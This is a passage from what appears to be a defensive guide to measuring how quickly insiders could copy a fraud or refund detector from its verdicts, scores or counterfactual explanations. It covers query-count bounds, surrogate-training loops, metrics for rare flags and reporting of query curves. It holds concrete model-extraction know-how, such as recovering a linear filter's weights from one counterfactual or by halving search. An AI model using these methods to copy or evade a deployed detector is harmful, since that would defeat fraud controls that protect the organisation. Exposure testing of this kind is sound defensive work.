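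At the other extreme, suppose the insurer sells 100 types of policy, each accounting for 1% of claims, and the filter holds either all the claims of one type or none at all. Each of the 100 filters that hold one type differs from the filter that holds nothing on only 1% of claims, but together they differ from it on every claim, so the coefficient is 100. A paid claim rules out only its own type. Even the engineer, who can compose any claim, may need 100 queries, because a claim can have only one policy type. An explanation that named the held type would reduce this to one query. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) mentions a related measure, the star number, which captures how far a class of models can isolate single inputs in this way and does not depend on the distribution of traffic.

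The insurer's filter is linear, so its coefficient can be small. If the features have a log-concave distribution, meaning roughly a single peak with tails that fall away at least exponentially, the coefficient stays below a constant as ε shrinks. Gaikwad's two rates then match up to constants, and an insider who can choose what to query gains little more than a constant factor from responses that reveal distance. (Claim amounts often have heavier tails than that, so the insurer shouldn't assume it.)

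The better rate doesn't help the clerk, because it depends on skipping inputs whose verdicts the insider can already predict, and the clerk can't skip any. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the classic result that a learner who takes examples as they come needs about d/ε of them, up to logarithmic factors. The estimate for the clerk therefore stays at about 10,000 claims even when traffic is well behaved.

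Gaikwad's paper is less clear about the engineer's case. Its model lets an insider query anything, including inputs that never occur in ordinary traffic. But the proof of the slower rate uses d key inputs whose verdicts can vary independently, each making up about ε/d of traffic, and bounds the chance that a query hits a particular key input at about that share, even if the insider chooses queries based on earlier answers. That bound holds for claims drawn from traffic, but an engineer who knows which inputs matter can submit them directly. With 20 key inputs and no referrals, the engineer learns all 20 verdicts in 20 queries.

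So this part of the proof doesn't apply to an insider who composes inputs. The policy-type example shows that such an insider still needs about 1/ε queries for some detectors, but fewer are enough for a linear detector with continuous features, because the engineer can use the halving search whatever the traffic looks like. Gaikwad accepts this for a single threshold, where an insider who runs the halving search with only the verdicts does as well as one who also sees referrals near the boundary. For the insurer's filter, the slower rate is a reasonable estimate for the clerk and the AI agent, and the faster rate for the engineer. If the test endpoint rejects claims with impossible values, the engineer has less room to search and may need more queries.

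### What one counterfactual can reveal

Otto and colleagues proved that a single exact counterfactual, the nearest input with the opposite verdict, can reveal a linear detector's entire boundary. The result depends on how the explanation tool measures distance.

Suppose the tool uses ordinary straight-line distance. The shortest path from a point to a flat boundary is perpendicular to the boundary, and so is the weight vector. The change from the original input to the counterfactual is therefore proportional to the weights. Since the counterfactual also lies on the boundary, it determines the threshold.

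For example, the refund detector from earlier flags a long-standing customer's refund when 0.4a + 0.8r > 3, where a is the amount in hundreds of dollars and r is the number of earlier refunds that month. The $450 refund with one earlier refund is the point (4.5, 1), with a score of 2.6. The nearest point on the boundary is (4.7, 1.4). Reaching it adds 0.2 to a and 0.4 to r, so the second weight must be twice the first. Putting the new point into 0.2a + 0.4r gives 1.5, so the clerk now knows that the boundary is 0.2a + 0.4r = 1.5, the same line as 0.4a + 0.8r = 3.

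This is consistent with the counting floor, because a counterfactual for the insurer's filter would list 20 values, and at 8 bits each they could carry all 160 bits in one response.

Other distance measures reveal less. If the tool adds up the sizes of the changes to all the features, the smallest change usually affects only the feature with the largest weight. For the same refund, the counterfactual would be (4.5, 1.5). The clerk would learn that earlier refunds count for more than the amount, and would learn one point on the boundary, but not the ratio of the two weights. If the tool measures only the largest single change, it can move every feature by the same amount, which reveals the direction of each feature's effect but not its strength. For both measures, Otto and colleagues show that an insider who chooses the inputs needs one more counterfactual than there are features, provided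 that the first input isn't on the boundary. The insurer's detector would take 21 counterfactuals, compared with one for straight-line distance.

Some tools deliberately return a counterfactual slightly beyond the boundary, so that small changes to it don't flip the verdict back. If the insider knows how far beyond the boundary it lies, one such counterfactual and one bare verdict are enough under straight-line distance. Under the two less revealing measures, the insider needs 21 of each.

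The theorem assumes that every feature can take any value and that the tool finds the exact nearest input. But some features, such as a customer's number of earlier refunds, can only be whole numbers, and many tools search only approximately. The insurer's appeal letter, which says the insurer would have paid a claim made after sixty days, describes a change to a single feature and probably gives a round number, so one such letter won't reveal 20 weights. But an internal tool that returns a full list of adjusted values, computed with straight-line distance, could reveal nearly all of the weights to anyone who saw a single explanation.

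### Comparing theory with a measured count

With d = 20 and the exercise's target of ε = 0.002, the estimates for the four insiders are as follows.

| Insider | Basis of the estimate | Formula | Queries | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Verdicts on claims as they arrive | d/ε | 10,000 | 50 weeks |
| AI agent | Verdicts on claims as they arrive | d/ε | 10,000 | 2.5 weeks |
| Analyst | Exact scores, with the threshold subtracted | d + 1 | 21 | A few hours |
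| Engineer | Verdicts on composed claims | d log₂(1/ε) | 179 | 18 seconds |

Experiments show roughly how large the constants left out of these formulas are. When Tramèr and colleagues copied linear models from verdicts alone, their best retraining method needed 827 queries on average to match the original on more than 99% of tested inputs. Their models had about 41 unknowns on average, so d log₂(1/ε) gives 272 at ε = 0.01, about a third of the measured count. The method of Lowd and Meek needed about 2,050 queries, or 50 for each unknown, because it searches for points extremely close to the boundary. If the factor of three from the retraining method applied to the insurer, the engineer would need around 540 queries. That factor comes from averages over a handful of models, so a measured count between 200 and 2,000 would be unsurprising.

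A much lower count needs an explanation. If a tester playing the clerk recovers all 20 weights to 8 bits from 90 verdicts, either the tester had information from somewhere else or there were far fewer possible filters to tell apart. In the first case, the endpoint may have returned a score, the held-out claims may have leaked into the surrogate's training data, or the tester may have known something that the profile doesn't mention. The second case is innocent. It arises if, for example, only three of the 20 features carry any weight or all the weights are round numbers, which lowers the floor. The referee can check this in the frozen copy.

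A much higher count usually reflects the testers' methods more than the detector. If the engineer's script needs 50,000 queries to copy a linear filter, it probably chooses its inputs badly or trains the wrong kind of surrogate, and a more capable insider would need fewer. The best possible insider would need at least as many queries as the counting floor and at most as many as a successful run used. When these two numbers are far apart, the team should report both.

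Otto and colleagues offer a more direct check for an insider who can't choose inputs. The referee takes a new claim and looks at the combinations of weights and threshold that fit every verdict the clerk has seen, checking whether any would result in the claim being paid and whether any would result in it being held. If all of them give the same result, the verdict is settled, meaning the clerk has enough information to be certain of it. In the refund example, a pass at $450 and a flag at $600 settle the verdict at $700, because a linear detector's verdict changes at most once along a line. With 20 features, the check is a small linear program, a standard optimisation problem that ordinary software solves quickly. The referee can run it on every held-out claim and plot the share of settled verdicts week by week. If a linear surrogate gets a settled claim wrong, it doesn't fit all the verdicts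 the clerk had already seen.

These checks all rely on the filter being linear. For neural networks, no number of queries is guaranteed to be enough, even with exact scores. Tramèr and colleagues copied a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters, using queries that each returned five class probabilities. With one query for every two unknowns, the copy matched the original on 98.17% of test inputs. The match rose to 99.89% with two queries per unknown and 99.96% with five. For larger networks and for ensembles of decision trees, the measured query curve is a better guide than theory.

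## Running the queries and training a surrogate

Theory gives an estimate of how many queries an insider needs. To measure the number, the red team queries the frozen copy, trains a surrogate on the responses, and has the referee score the surrogate. The team then repeats the process with more queries.

### The measurement loop

One run for the insurer's clerk goes as follows.

1. The referee sets aside held-out claims for scoring the surrogates, such as four weeks of claims that arrived after any the clerk will see. That gives about 40,000 claims, including 400 holds.
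2. A script takes 100 claims that the clerk's profile allows and sends them to the frozen copy.
3. The copy returns "paid" or "held", and the script records each claim, the response and the running count.
4. The script trains a surrogate on everything it has recorded so far.
5. The referee runs the surrogate on the held-out claims and compares its verdicts with the copy's.
6. The script fetches more claims and repeats steps 3 to 5 at 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 queries.

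Each pass adds one point to the query curve. The last point represents 50 weeks of the clerk's work, but the script should reach it in minutes.

The script has to choose the surrogate's settings, such as its size and when to stop training, by testing on examples outside the training data. In *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, Rigaki and Garcia (2022) used 20% of their queries for this validation and 10% for a random starting set. They split the rest equally among rounds and retrained the surrogate from scratch in each one. With 4,000 queries, that meant 800 for validation, 400 to start and four rounds of 700. All 4,000 count because an insider would have to observe the validation verdicts too.

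Validation is harder when flags are rare. After 1,000 claims the clerk has seen about ten holds, so setting aside a fifth of the claims for validation would leave only about two holds to test on. The script can instead divide the claims into five parts, train five times with a different part left out for testing each time, and average the five results. Once it has chosen the settings, it trains the final surrogate on all 1,000 claims.

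Because the clerk's early results depend heavily on luck, the team should repeat the whole loop with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes every random choice in a run, including which claims arrive and where the surrogate's training starts. Gaikwad averaged 20 seeds at every budget, while Rigaki and Garcia ran each of their experiments on published malware classifiers five times. Writing down the seeds in advance stops anyone from quietly dropping an unlucky run.

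Within one seed, each larger set of queries should contain the smaller ones. Otherwise a jump in the curve may only mean that the larger set had better claims. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) put a pool of 100,000 queries in a fixed random order and used the first 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

### Three ways of choosing inputs

Step 2 depends on which insider the script represents. For the clerk, the script draws claims at random from ordinary traffic. The AI agent sees the same responses and starts with the same knowledge, so the clerk's curve also applies to the agent, though the agent makes queries 20 times as fast. For the analyst, the script also draws claims from ordinary traffic, but the analyst sees scores, which requires a separate run.

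For an insider who chooses queries deliberately, the script uses the surrogate to select them. After each round, the surrogate estimates the probability of a hold for every unsent claim in a pool. The script then sends the claims whose probability is closest to one half, since their verdicts are the hardest to predict. One weakness is that these claims may be near-copies of one another. Rigaki and Garcia also tried grouping the 10,000 most uncertain files into clusters and querying only the file at the centre of each. Selecting by uncertainty alone often did about as well. Both methods select from existing inputs, so the team should add the halving search for the engineer, who can compose claims.

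For someone who receives reasons, the script again draws claims at random, but the copy returns an explanation with each verdict. If the explanation is a counterfactual, each query gives the surrogate two labelled examples, the claim itself and a nearby claim with the opposite verdict.

The team should run all three, even if it mainly worries about one insider. Comparing random and chosen queries that get the same type of response shows how much choosing the queries helps, and comparing random queries with and without explanations shows how much the explanations help. If the team runs only the engineer's version, it can't tell whether the choice of queries or the explanations made the filter easy to copy.

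Another reason is that a supposedly stronger strategy sometimes does worse than random selection. When Rigaki and Garcia copied four commercial antivirus products, choosing uncertain files raised one surrogate's agreement with the first product from 73% to 92%. With the second product, the same method lowered agreement for the same type of surrogate from 92% to 88%. An early surrogate can be confidently wrong about a whole region of inputs, and a script that queries only the files the surrogate is uncertain about will miss that region. If the chosen-query curve falls below the random one, the team should fix the strategy or use the random curve as the better estimate of what a deliberate insider could do.

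### Gaikwad's comparison on seven tasks

Gaikwad tested all three approaches on a task that sorts people in California into two income groups using 68 features. The detector and the surrogate were both logistic regressions. The table shows the share of held-out inputs on which the two models disagreed, averaged over 20 seeds.

| Queries | Random inputs, verdict only | Chosen inputs, verdict only | Random inputs, verdict and counterfactual |
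|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.342 | 0.369 | 0.124 |
| 50 | 0.192 | 0.185 | 0.095 |
| 200 | 0.095 | 0.053 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.0002 | 0.00006 |

Choosing inputs made little difference in the first 50 queries, presumably because the surrogate was still too inaccurate to show which inputs were informative. By 1,000 queries, choosing inputs had cut disagreement to a quarter of its level with random inputs. Counterfactuals helped from the start, and five queries with them improved the surrogate more than 50 without. Because the counterfactual runs used random inputs, the table has no column for an insider who chooses inputs and also receives counterfactuals. If the insurer's test endpoint returned explanations, the engineer would be in that position, and the team would need a fourth run.

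Gaikwad also compared random queries with and without counterfactuals on six other tasks. The last column below gives the reported ratio between the numbers of queries the two methods needed to reduce disagreement to 0.02.

| Task | Features | Detector's accuracy | Times as many queries without counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income group | 68 | 78.6% | more than 25 |
| Questions that ask for a number | 384 | 88.7% | 40 |
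| Positive or negative reviews | 384 | 83.1% | 200 |
| Toxic comments | 384 | 77.5% | 200 |
| Sports news or other news | 384 | 98.1% | about 5 |
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 784 | 99.5% | about 5 |
| T-shirt or pullover | 784 | 94.1% | about 10 |

The income ratio of 25 looks too high given the detailed results. It compares the first budgets in the table with disagreement below 0.02, which were 5,000 queries without counterfactuals and 200 with them. But disagreement without counterfactuals had already fallen to 0.024 at 1,000 queries. Interpolating between the tabulated budgets suggests that it crossed 0.02 at roughly 1,200 queries, which would put the ratio nearer to six. The other ratios could be off by similar amounts if they also compare widely spaced budgets. A team reporting queries to target could get a more accurate figure by adding budgets around the point where the curve crosses the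 target.

The three detectors with accuracy above 94% had the smallest ratios. A likely reason is that when two classes lie far apart, few inputs fall near the boundary, so even a rough copy predicts most verdicts and counterfactuals add less. Seven tasks are too few to settle this.

With random verdicts, halving the disagreement took about 2.4 times as many queries on the income task but almost nine times as many on the clothing task, according to Gaikwad's fitted curves. A team that stops at 10,000 queries and extends the curve by eye could therefore be far off, and should mark any extension as a guess.

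The disagreement figures don't carry over to the insurer's filter, where even a surrogate that never predicts a hold would have lower disagreement than most entries in the income table. The comparison between columns is the useful part, and a defender can repeat it on its own detector.

### Which kind of model to train

Gaikwad's surrogate belonged to the same family of models as the detector, so it could have become an exact copy. An insider may not know which family to use. The engineer at the insurer knows that the score is a weighted sum and can train a linear surrogate with 21 unknowns. The clerk doesn't know this, so a script that simulates the clerk should try several families and use validation to choose one.

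The type of data is a better guide to choosing the surrogate's model family than a guess about the detector's family. Rigaki and Garcia copied published malware classifiers using only their verdicts, with neural networks and boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees) as surrogates. One detector, Ember2018, also used boosted trees. After 25,000 queries that the script chose by clustering uncertain files, the tree surrogate agreed with Ember2018 on 97.2% of test files, while a plain neural network agreed on 90.1%. When the detector was a neural network, trees still did slightly better, at 98.7% against 98.2%. Rigaki and Garcia point out that boosted trees tend to do well on this kind of data, in which most of a file's 2,381 features are empty.

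### What the insider knew before the first query

A surrogate can also learn from data that did not come from the detector. Rigaki and Garcia's results with the four antivirus products show how much this can matter. They allowed 4,000 queries, each of which returned only a verdict. In some runs they also trained the surrogate on a large public collection of files already labelled as malicious or harmless, weighting the data so that the product's verdicts made up 80% of the training signal. The table gives agreement on the test files, measured with each surrogate's threshold set to flag 1% of harmless files. Each 4,000-query entry is the best result over the query strategies.

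| Product | Network with no outside data, 4,000 queries | Same network with outside data, 4,000 queries | With outside data, about 140,000 queries | Knowing only which files are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV1 | 78.55% | 97.37% | 96.67% | 98.20% |
| AV2 | 82.38% | 99.00% | 99.16% | 99.94% |
| AV3 | 82.79% | 98.58% | 98.55% | 99.47% |
| AV4 | 78.82% | 96.93% | 97.16% | 96.91% |

The main result from this work is up to 99% agreement in under 4,000 queries, but this is less impressive next to the last column, which gives the product's own accuracy on the test files. That accuracy is also how often someone who knew which files were malicious, but had never seen the product, would agree with it. The best surrogate did worse than this on three of the four products and only 0.02 percentage points better on the fourth. Using 35 times as many queries changed agreement by less than one point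 in either direction. Most of the agreement may therefore reflect knowledge of malware and very little knowledge of the product.

Agreement also depends on the mix of files. The test set contained 30,482 malicious files and 12,130 harmless ones, so 72% were malicious. An office computer holds mostly harmless files, so agreement on the test set doesn't predict agreement there.

Rigaki and Garcia (2023), in *The Power of MEME*, later used 2,048 queries, again with a large labelled collection, to train surrogates that reached 97.3%, 98.9% and 98.4% agreement with three published classifiers. The surrogate with 98.4% agreement shared only four of its ten most influential features with the detector it copied, so it predicted the verdicts well but apparently reached them in a different way.

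A defender can separate what the insider already knew from what the queries taught by starting every curve at zero queries. The script trains a surrogate on whatever the access profile grants at the start, such as past claims with the investigators' findings, and the referee scores it before the detector returns any verdicts. If this surrogate predicts 60 of a week's 100 holds and one trained with 2,000 queries predicts 70, the detector's responses added ten. The results should include both numbers because the insider can predict 70 holds, but restricting the detector's responses could remove at most the added ten.

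Even unlabelled examples of ordinary traffic can help an insider copy a detector. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) varied both the data an insider held and the method for choosing queries, and found that the data mattered more. For a standard set of small photographs, they estimated that a random input had a 0.00001% chance of resembling the detector's training data. One published method that starts with no data uses 20 million queries, but they found that 3,000 relevant photographs could be enough to build a usable copy.

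They conclude that people often exaggerate the threat from copying, because an outsider who has to collect relevant data spends about as much as the owner did. That argument is weaker for an insider, whose employer supplies the relevant inputs as part of the job. Their experiments also measured how well the copy did its task, not how often it agreed with the original, and gave the adversary full probabilities instead of verdicts. Their general point still applies to an exposure exercise, where changing the pool of claims can change the result more than changing the query strategy, so the profile should name the pool.

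If the insider's examples come from somewhere else, the copy is usually worse. Rigaki and Garcia copied two classifiers from the Sorel20m collection using files from the Ember collection, which overlaps little with it. The best surrogates reached about 96% agreement, compared with 99% when the files came from Sorel20m. They also changed the test files to Ember, on which the classifiers made more mistakes, so the insider's data did not cause all of the drop. To isolate the effect of the insider's data, a defender should change the training pool and keep the held-out inputs the same.

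### Detectors that read text

In many text detectors, an encoder turns each message into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a simple classifier scores those numbers. The encoder is usually a language model that somebody else has trained. In the four text tasks in Gaikwad's experiments, an encoder called MiniLM-L6 produced 384 numbers for each text, and a logistic regression used them to classify the text.

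The surrogate in those experiments used the same encoder as the detector, so it only had to learn a flat boundary in the encoder's output space. An insider with a different encoder would also have to learn how its outputs correspond to those of the detector's encoder. Gaikwad warns that neither the theoretical rates nor the search that counterfactuals make possible obviously carries over to that case.

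A team testing a text detector should therefore run the loop at least twice, once with the detector's own encoder and once with a different public one. The difference shows how much knowing the detector's encoder helps an insider. An engineer can probably find the encoder's name in a configuration file. A moderator who sees only messages and verdicts can't, but could save the responses and train a surrogate with each of ten public encoders, which takes computing time but no further queries. The script for the moderator should therefore try several encoders too. Keeping the name secret protects the detector much more if the organisation has retrained the encoder on its own data, because the insider then can't download it.

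The team should also test the explanations that staff see on their screens. Gaikwad's counterfactual for a text was the nearest point across the boundary in embedding space. That point is a list of 384 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. Staff are more likely to see a highlighted phrase or a short reason, so the ratios of 40 and 200 in the table above apply to a kind of explanation that few moderators would receive.

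### When more queries produce a worse copy

A query curve can fall as the number of queries grows. Liu, Zhao and colleagues studied this in language models that write text. They used each method to train an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter target. They then measured how closely the two models' replies to 3,000 held-out prompts matched, on a scale where identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score about 0.

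| Method | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD: train directly on the target's replies | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA: also learn to prefer the target's replies to the copy's own | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching: train only on the answer taken from each reply | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS: expand a few questions with templates and follow-ups | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

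Three of the four copies resembled the target less after 10,000 queries than after 100, and the fourth did not improve. The share of repeated four-word sequences in the SeqKD copy's replies rose from 12% to 46%, but its accuracy on test questions barely changed (from 60.7% to 60.5%). Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to how each method collects and uses the replies. They also kept the final state of every training run instead of the best one, so any deterioration near the end of a run affected the results.

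A surrogate for a detector produces only a verdict, so it can't repeat itself, but Rigaki and Garcia's results include similar declines. Their tree surrogate agreed with Ember2018 on 97.3% of files after 25,000 queries about uncertain files, but on only 95.9% when it trained on all 200,000 files in the pool. The larger set included many more easy files, which may have made the surrogate fit the boundary less closely.

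If the curve falls, the cause is the way the tester trains the surrogate. The best possible copy never gets worse as responses accumulate, because someone with 10,000 responses can discard 9,000 and train on the rest. The script should therefore keep its earlier surrogates and, at each budget, submit the one that does best in validation. The referee must not use the held-out claims to make that choice, because picking the luckiest of several surrogates makes the detector look more exposed than it is.

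### Leaks, mismatches and weak testers

A run can finish without an error message and still produce the wrong curve. Some mistakes make the detector look more exposed than it is. The most common is probably leakage, where the surrogate trains on something that reveals the held-out verdicts.

Duplicates are the simplest kind of leak. Liu and colleagues removed any prompt that matched an evaluation prompt, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. That catches exact copies, but it would miss two claims from one customer for the same broken window that differ by a dollar. Rigaki and Garcia split their antivirus files by date, which prevents a surrogate from learning from later files. However, all the malicious files came from ten families, so many of the later ones may have had close relatives in the training pool. At the insurer, the referee can split the claims by date and also keep all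 of a customer's claims on the same side. Comparing agreement on held-out claims that resemble a training claim with agreement on those that don't is also useful, because a large difference suggests that the surrogate has partly memorized old cases.

A field in the record can also reveal the verdict. If the team exports claims after the insurer has closed them, the payment date shows which ones the filter held. The surrogate will learn to use that date within a few dozen queries and appear to have learned the filter. The team can prevent this by using each record as it stood when the claim arrived.

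Testers can also know more than the access profile allows. Rigaki and Garcia's best surrogate for the published classifiers was given each file's features and whether the file was actually malicious. They considered this realistic for a malware author, who knows which files are malicious. The extra information raised agreement with Ember2018 from 90.1% to 97.8%. An insurance clerk doesn't know whether a new claim is fraudulent, so a script with that input would not represent the clerk. Smaller advantages are easier to miss. The red team may scale the features using averages from the filter's training data, drop features that a colleague has called unimportant, or set the surrogate's threshold to hold exactly 1% of claims because the project brief mentioned that rate. The referee should go through the script line by line and ask where the insider would have got each number.

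If the offline copy differs from production, the error can go in either direction. Rigaki and Garcia disconnected their antivirus products from the internet so that updates couldn't change them mid-experiment. This made the runs repeatable, but the results apply to products that could not reach their makers' servers. They also had each product scan files without running them, and note that some products might have responded differently to a running program. The insurer can check for such differences at the end as well as at the start. The referee scores the finished surrogate against the live filter's verdicts from last week, which requires no new queries. If the surrogate predicts 90 of 100 holds on the copy but only 70 in production, the copy is missing something that production has, or the live filter has changed since the team froze the copy.

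A weak tester is the most dangerous problem, because it makes the detector look safer than it is and nobody has a reason to question a reassuring result. Gaikwad's income experiment shows how large the error can be. Its counterfactuals were exact and used straight-line distance, so by Otto and colleagues' result a single one was enough to reveal the whole boundary. Yet after 50 of them, Gaikwad's surrogate still disagreed with the detector on 9.5% of inputs. Gaikwad evidently trained it on the counterfactuals as ordinary labelled examples, without using the fact that each was the nearest point across the boundary. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, raise a similar concern that tests of whether language models reveal their training data may understate the risk because they try too few settings.

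The team can check for a weak tester by running the script on a practice filter that has 20 invented weights and holds 1% of claims. Since the team knows the weights, it can see whether the script recovers them in roughly the number of queries that theory predicts. If the script fails on the practice filter, its failure on the real filter is no evidence that the real filter is hard to copy.

The team can also train the surrogate on far more verdicts than any insider could collect, such as half a million from the frozen copy. If the surrogate still misses the target, the problem is probably the model family or the training method, and a different surrogate might reach the target with a few thousand verdicts.

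Finally, the referee can give the recorded queries and responses to someone who did not write the script and allow them a week to train a better surrogate. For the clerk's profile, this is a complete second attempt, because the clerk could not have chosen different claims. For the engineer's profile, the second person also needs access to the copy and a new query budget, because the queries in the first script may have been poorly chosen.

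## What to measure and report

The insurer's filter holds 100 of the 10,000 claims it scores in a week. A blank surrogate, one that never predicts a hold, misses all 100 but still agrees with the filter on 99.0% of claims. A trained surrogate that predicts 90 of the holds and adds 50 false ones makes 60 mistakes and agrees on 99.4%. The two agreement figures differ by only 0.4 percentage points, even though the trained surrogate gives someone a great deal of knowledge about the filter and the blank one gives none.

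### Measures for rare flags

Flag agreement, which counts only the claims the filter held, is 90% for the trained surrogate and zero for the blank one. But a surrogate that predicts a hold for every claim would score 100%, so the team also needs to measure precision, the share of the surrogate's predicted holds that were correct. The trained surrogate predicted 140 holds and got 90 right, a precision of 64%.

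The team should also measure agreement near the threshold, where verdicts are hardest to guess. The referee can take the 100 held claims and the 100 highest-scoring paid claims. The blank surrogate gets half of these right. If all 50 of the trained surrogate's false holds are among them, it gets 140 of the 200 right, or 70%. If its false holds are all elsewhere, it gets 95% right, and its mistakes come from misjudging some kind of ordinary claim.

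| Measure | Blank surrogate | Trained surrogate | Surrogate that just meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds predicted, false holds | 0, 0 | 90, 50 | 90, 10 |
| Agreement | 99.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Flag agreement | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | None to measure | 64% | 90% |
| Agreement near the threshold | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

(The last two columns assume that all false holds fall near the threshold.)

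*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) similarly reports results on a whole test set of simulated payments and again on the cases that a baseline model scored between 0.2 and 0.8. It warns that this subset depends on the baseline's uncertainty, so it does not give an unbiased comparison between models. In an exposure exercise, the referee should use the detector's scores to choose the claims near the threshold. If the referee used each surrogate's own scores instead, the surrogates would be tested on different claims.

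The Matthews correlation coefficient in the last row is useful for readers who want a single number. It measures the correlation between two sets of verdicts and ranges from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on fraud detection, uses it because it remains informative when fraud is very rare. The formula gives zero divided by zero for the blank surrogate, and analysts usually record this as 0.

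*SAGE* also reports the share of fraud that a model catches when its false alarms are fixed at one in 10,000 legitimate cases. An exposure exercise can similarly fix the surrogate's rate of false holds at the target's level, about one in 1,000 paid claims, and report flag agreement at that rate. This makes surrogates that predict many holds comparable with those that predict few. The script has to set the surrogate's threshold on separate validation claims rather than the held-out ones.

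Some of these figures also change when the detector flags more or fewer inputs. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) examines how class balance changes the meaning of a score. Suppose next year's filter holds 10% of claims, and a surrogate again predicts 90% of holds and wrongly predicts a hold for the same share of paid claims as before. The surrogate's precision would rise from 64% to 95%, although it would be no better at judging either kind of claim. A team that compares two versions of a detector should therefore report the flag rate beside every figure.

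Commercial tools often report plain agreement first. Dreadnode's *Extraction*, a guide to software that copies a classifier through its interface, says that fidelity above about 0.9 means an attacker has a functional clone. By that rule, the blank surrogate is a functional clone of the insurer's filter. In the guide's example, the software copied a fraud classifier to about 0.94 fidelity in a few hundred queries. If that classifier flags fewer than 6% of transactions, a blank surrogate, which flags nothing, would have had higher fidelity without any queries. The software also reports fidelity for each class and plots fidelity against the query budget, and a defender should read those outputs first.

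### When equally good copies disagree

Two surrogates that each predict 90 holds may predict the same 90 or different ones. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) copied neural networks trained on census data and made thousands of slight variants of each copy by randomly switching off a small share of its units. With one copying method, the variants' agreement with the original stayed above 91% on all three census tasks. But on the income prediction task, with no more than 3% of units off, different variants made conflicting predictions for between 20% and 74% of people. The most divergent variant conflicted on only 8% to 10% of people.

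The 74% is partly due to the large number of variants, because with 5,000 at each setting, one odd variant is enough to put a person in the conflicting group. The variants also came from a single copy, so they don't show how much separate attempts would differ. An exposure exercise already includes separate attempts, so the referee can count how many of the 20 surrogates predicted each held claim. If 18 or more did, almost any insider with that access would learn to predict it too, but if only three did, an insider would need luck to learn it.

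### The query curve and queries to target

The main result is a query curve for each access profile, which plots flag agreement at the fixed rate of false holds against the number of queries. Readers can also use the curve to find queries to target, the number of queries needed to reach a set level of agreement. Oksuz and colleagues recommend the same two measures for copying attacks, reporting fidelity at every query budget and comparing query counts at a fixed fidelity.

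A privacy audit shows why a report should give the curve before any threshold. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how often a private detail had to appear in a language model's training data before the model would repeat it. After 50 appearances, Gemma-3 repeated 61.7% of the details and VaultGemma repeated 45.8%. After 20, the figures were 7.7% and 6.3%. The curves are fairly close, but the first tested frequency at which a model repeated half the details is "50" for Gemma-3 and "not observed" for VaultGemma. Noor and colleagues therefore treat the curve as their primary result and such thresholds as descriptive summaries.

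A report still needs a queries-to-target figure, because people have to compare it with how many claims a clerk handles in a year. It should also give the spread over runs, and the fast end of that spread matters most. Half of the insiders who tried would reach the target by the median count, and one in ten would reach it by the 10th-percentile count. An organisation usually has more than one person in a position to try. If thirty clerks each studied the filter separately, the chance that at least one would reach the target within the 10th-percentile count is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Most clerks will never try, but the organisation can't assume that those who do will be slow to reach the target.

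With 20 runs, the simplest estimate of the 10th percentile is the second-fastest run, but there is a 39% chance that this run is slower than the true 10th percentile. The fastest of 29 runs is a more cautious choice, because the chance that all 29 are slower than the true value is 0.9²⁹, just under 5%. Since runs on the frozen copy take few resources, the team may prefer to do several hundred.

The limited number of held-out claims also adds error. If a surrogate predicts 90 of one week's 100 holds, the 95% margin is about six percentage points either way. With 400 holds from four weeks, it falls to about three. Meta's privacy-auditing software, which Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025) describe in *PrivacyGuard*, calculates these margins by resampling the test records and recalculating each metric, 1,000 times in one experiment. The insurer can do the same, but it should resample customers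 instead of claims, because one customer's claims tend to be similar. The team also needs fresh runs, because resampling doesn't capture how much the result depends on which queries happened to be chosen.

Melis and colleagues also report average-case and worst-case figures together. They tested two attacks that try to tell whether a photograph was in a model's training data. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the attacks scored 0.61 and 0.53 on average. Where each attack was most confident, the estimated privacy loss was 2.37 for one and 1.11 for the other, on a scale that starts at zero. An attack can do little better than guessing on average and still be confident and correct about a few records. For the same reason, an exposure report should give both the median and the lowest tenth.

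A surrogate can also reach the target by luck. One whose true flag agreement is 87% will predict at least 360 of 400 holds about 4% of the time, and the script repeats the test at every budget. When a run first reaches the target, the referee should check the surrogate on a second set of held-out claims before recording the count.

### Runs that never reach the target

If a run stops at 10,000 queries and the surrogate still predicts only 80 of 100 holds, the run would need more than 10,000 queries to reach the target. Statisticians call such a value censored. Recording it as 10,000 or dropping the run makes the detector look more exposed than it is. Suppose 8 of 20 runs reach the target, with a median of 6,000 queries. A team that drops the other twelve will report that median, although the median for all 20 runs is above 10,000. The team can still report how many queries the fastest tenth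 of runs took, because that tenth is only two runs and both reached the target.

If runs stop at different budgets, perhaps because some crashed, the team can use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early. At each query count where a run succeeds, the estimator divides the number of successes by the number of runs still going. A run that crashed at 3,000 queries is included in the number still going up to 3,000 and excluded afterwards.

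Sometimes every run fails. Noor and colleagues found that models trained with a privacy-protecting method repeated none of the planted details in 9,600 tests. They warn that this doesn't prove extraction is impossible, because the result covers only the attacks and frequencies they tested.

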